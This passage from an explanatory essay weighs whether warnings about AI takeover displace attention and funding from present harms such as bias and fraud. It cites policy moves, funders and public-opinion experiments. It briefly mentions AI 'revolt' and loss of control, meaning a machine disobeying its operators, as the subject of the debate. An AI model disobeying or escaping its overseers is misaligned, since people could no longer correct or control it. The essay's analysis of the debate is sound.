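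Critics can also reply that their main concern was always how institutions use limited money and time, rather than public opinion. A person can worry about two risks at once, but money a foundation spends on one, or time a parliamentary committee gives it, is not available for the other. An editorial in Nature in June 2023 argued that talk of an AI doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging investment and letting a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report, was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through another organisation.

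The experiments can't settle this argument, and the evidence from politics is mixed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. That looks like the displacement the critics feared, but the institute also took on present harms such as fraud and child abuse images. The EU's AI Act regulates both hiring software and the largest general-purpose models. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, it cited missing technical standards and the burden on companies, rather than a need to address machine revolt first.

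Funding is harder to assess because we would have to know where the money would otherwise have gone. If a foundation moves $10 million from research on biased algorithms to research on revolt, the critics are right about that money, but research on bias loses nothing if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on pandemics or malaria. Someone could check this by following the grants of a few large funders over time and comparing committee hearings before and after the warnings of 2023.

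Revolt stories may distract people more from gradual dependence than from bias or fraud. Bias and fraud have victims who can complain and journalists who report on them, but dependence usually has neither until late. As the first section noted, the International AI Safety Report 2026 covers only the active form in its chapter on loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test for this distraction, but they could easily adapt their experiments to show people a story about a machine that disobeys and then ask how worried they are about the grid controller that does everything its operators want.
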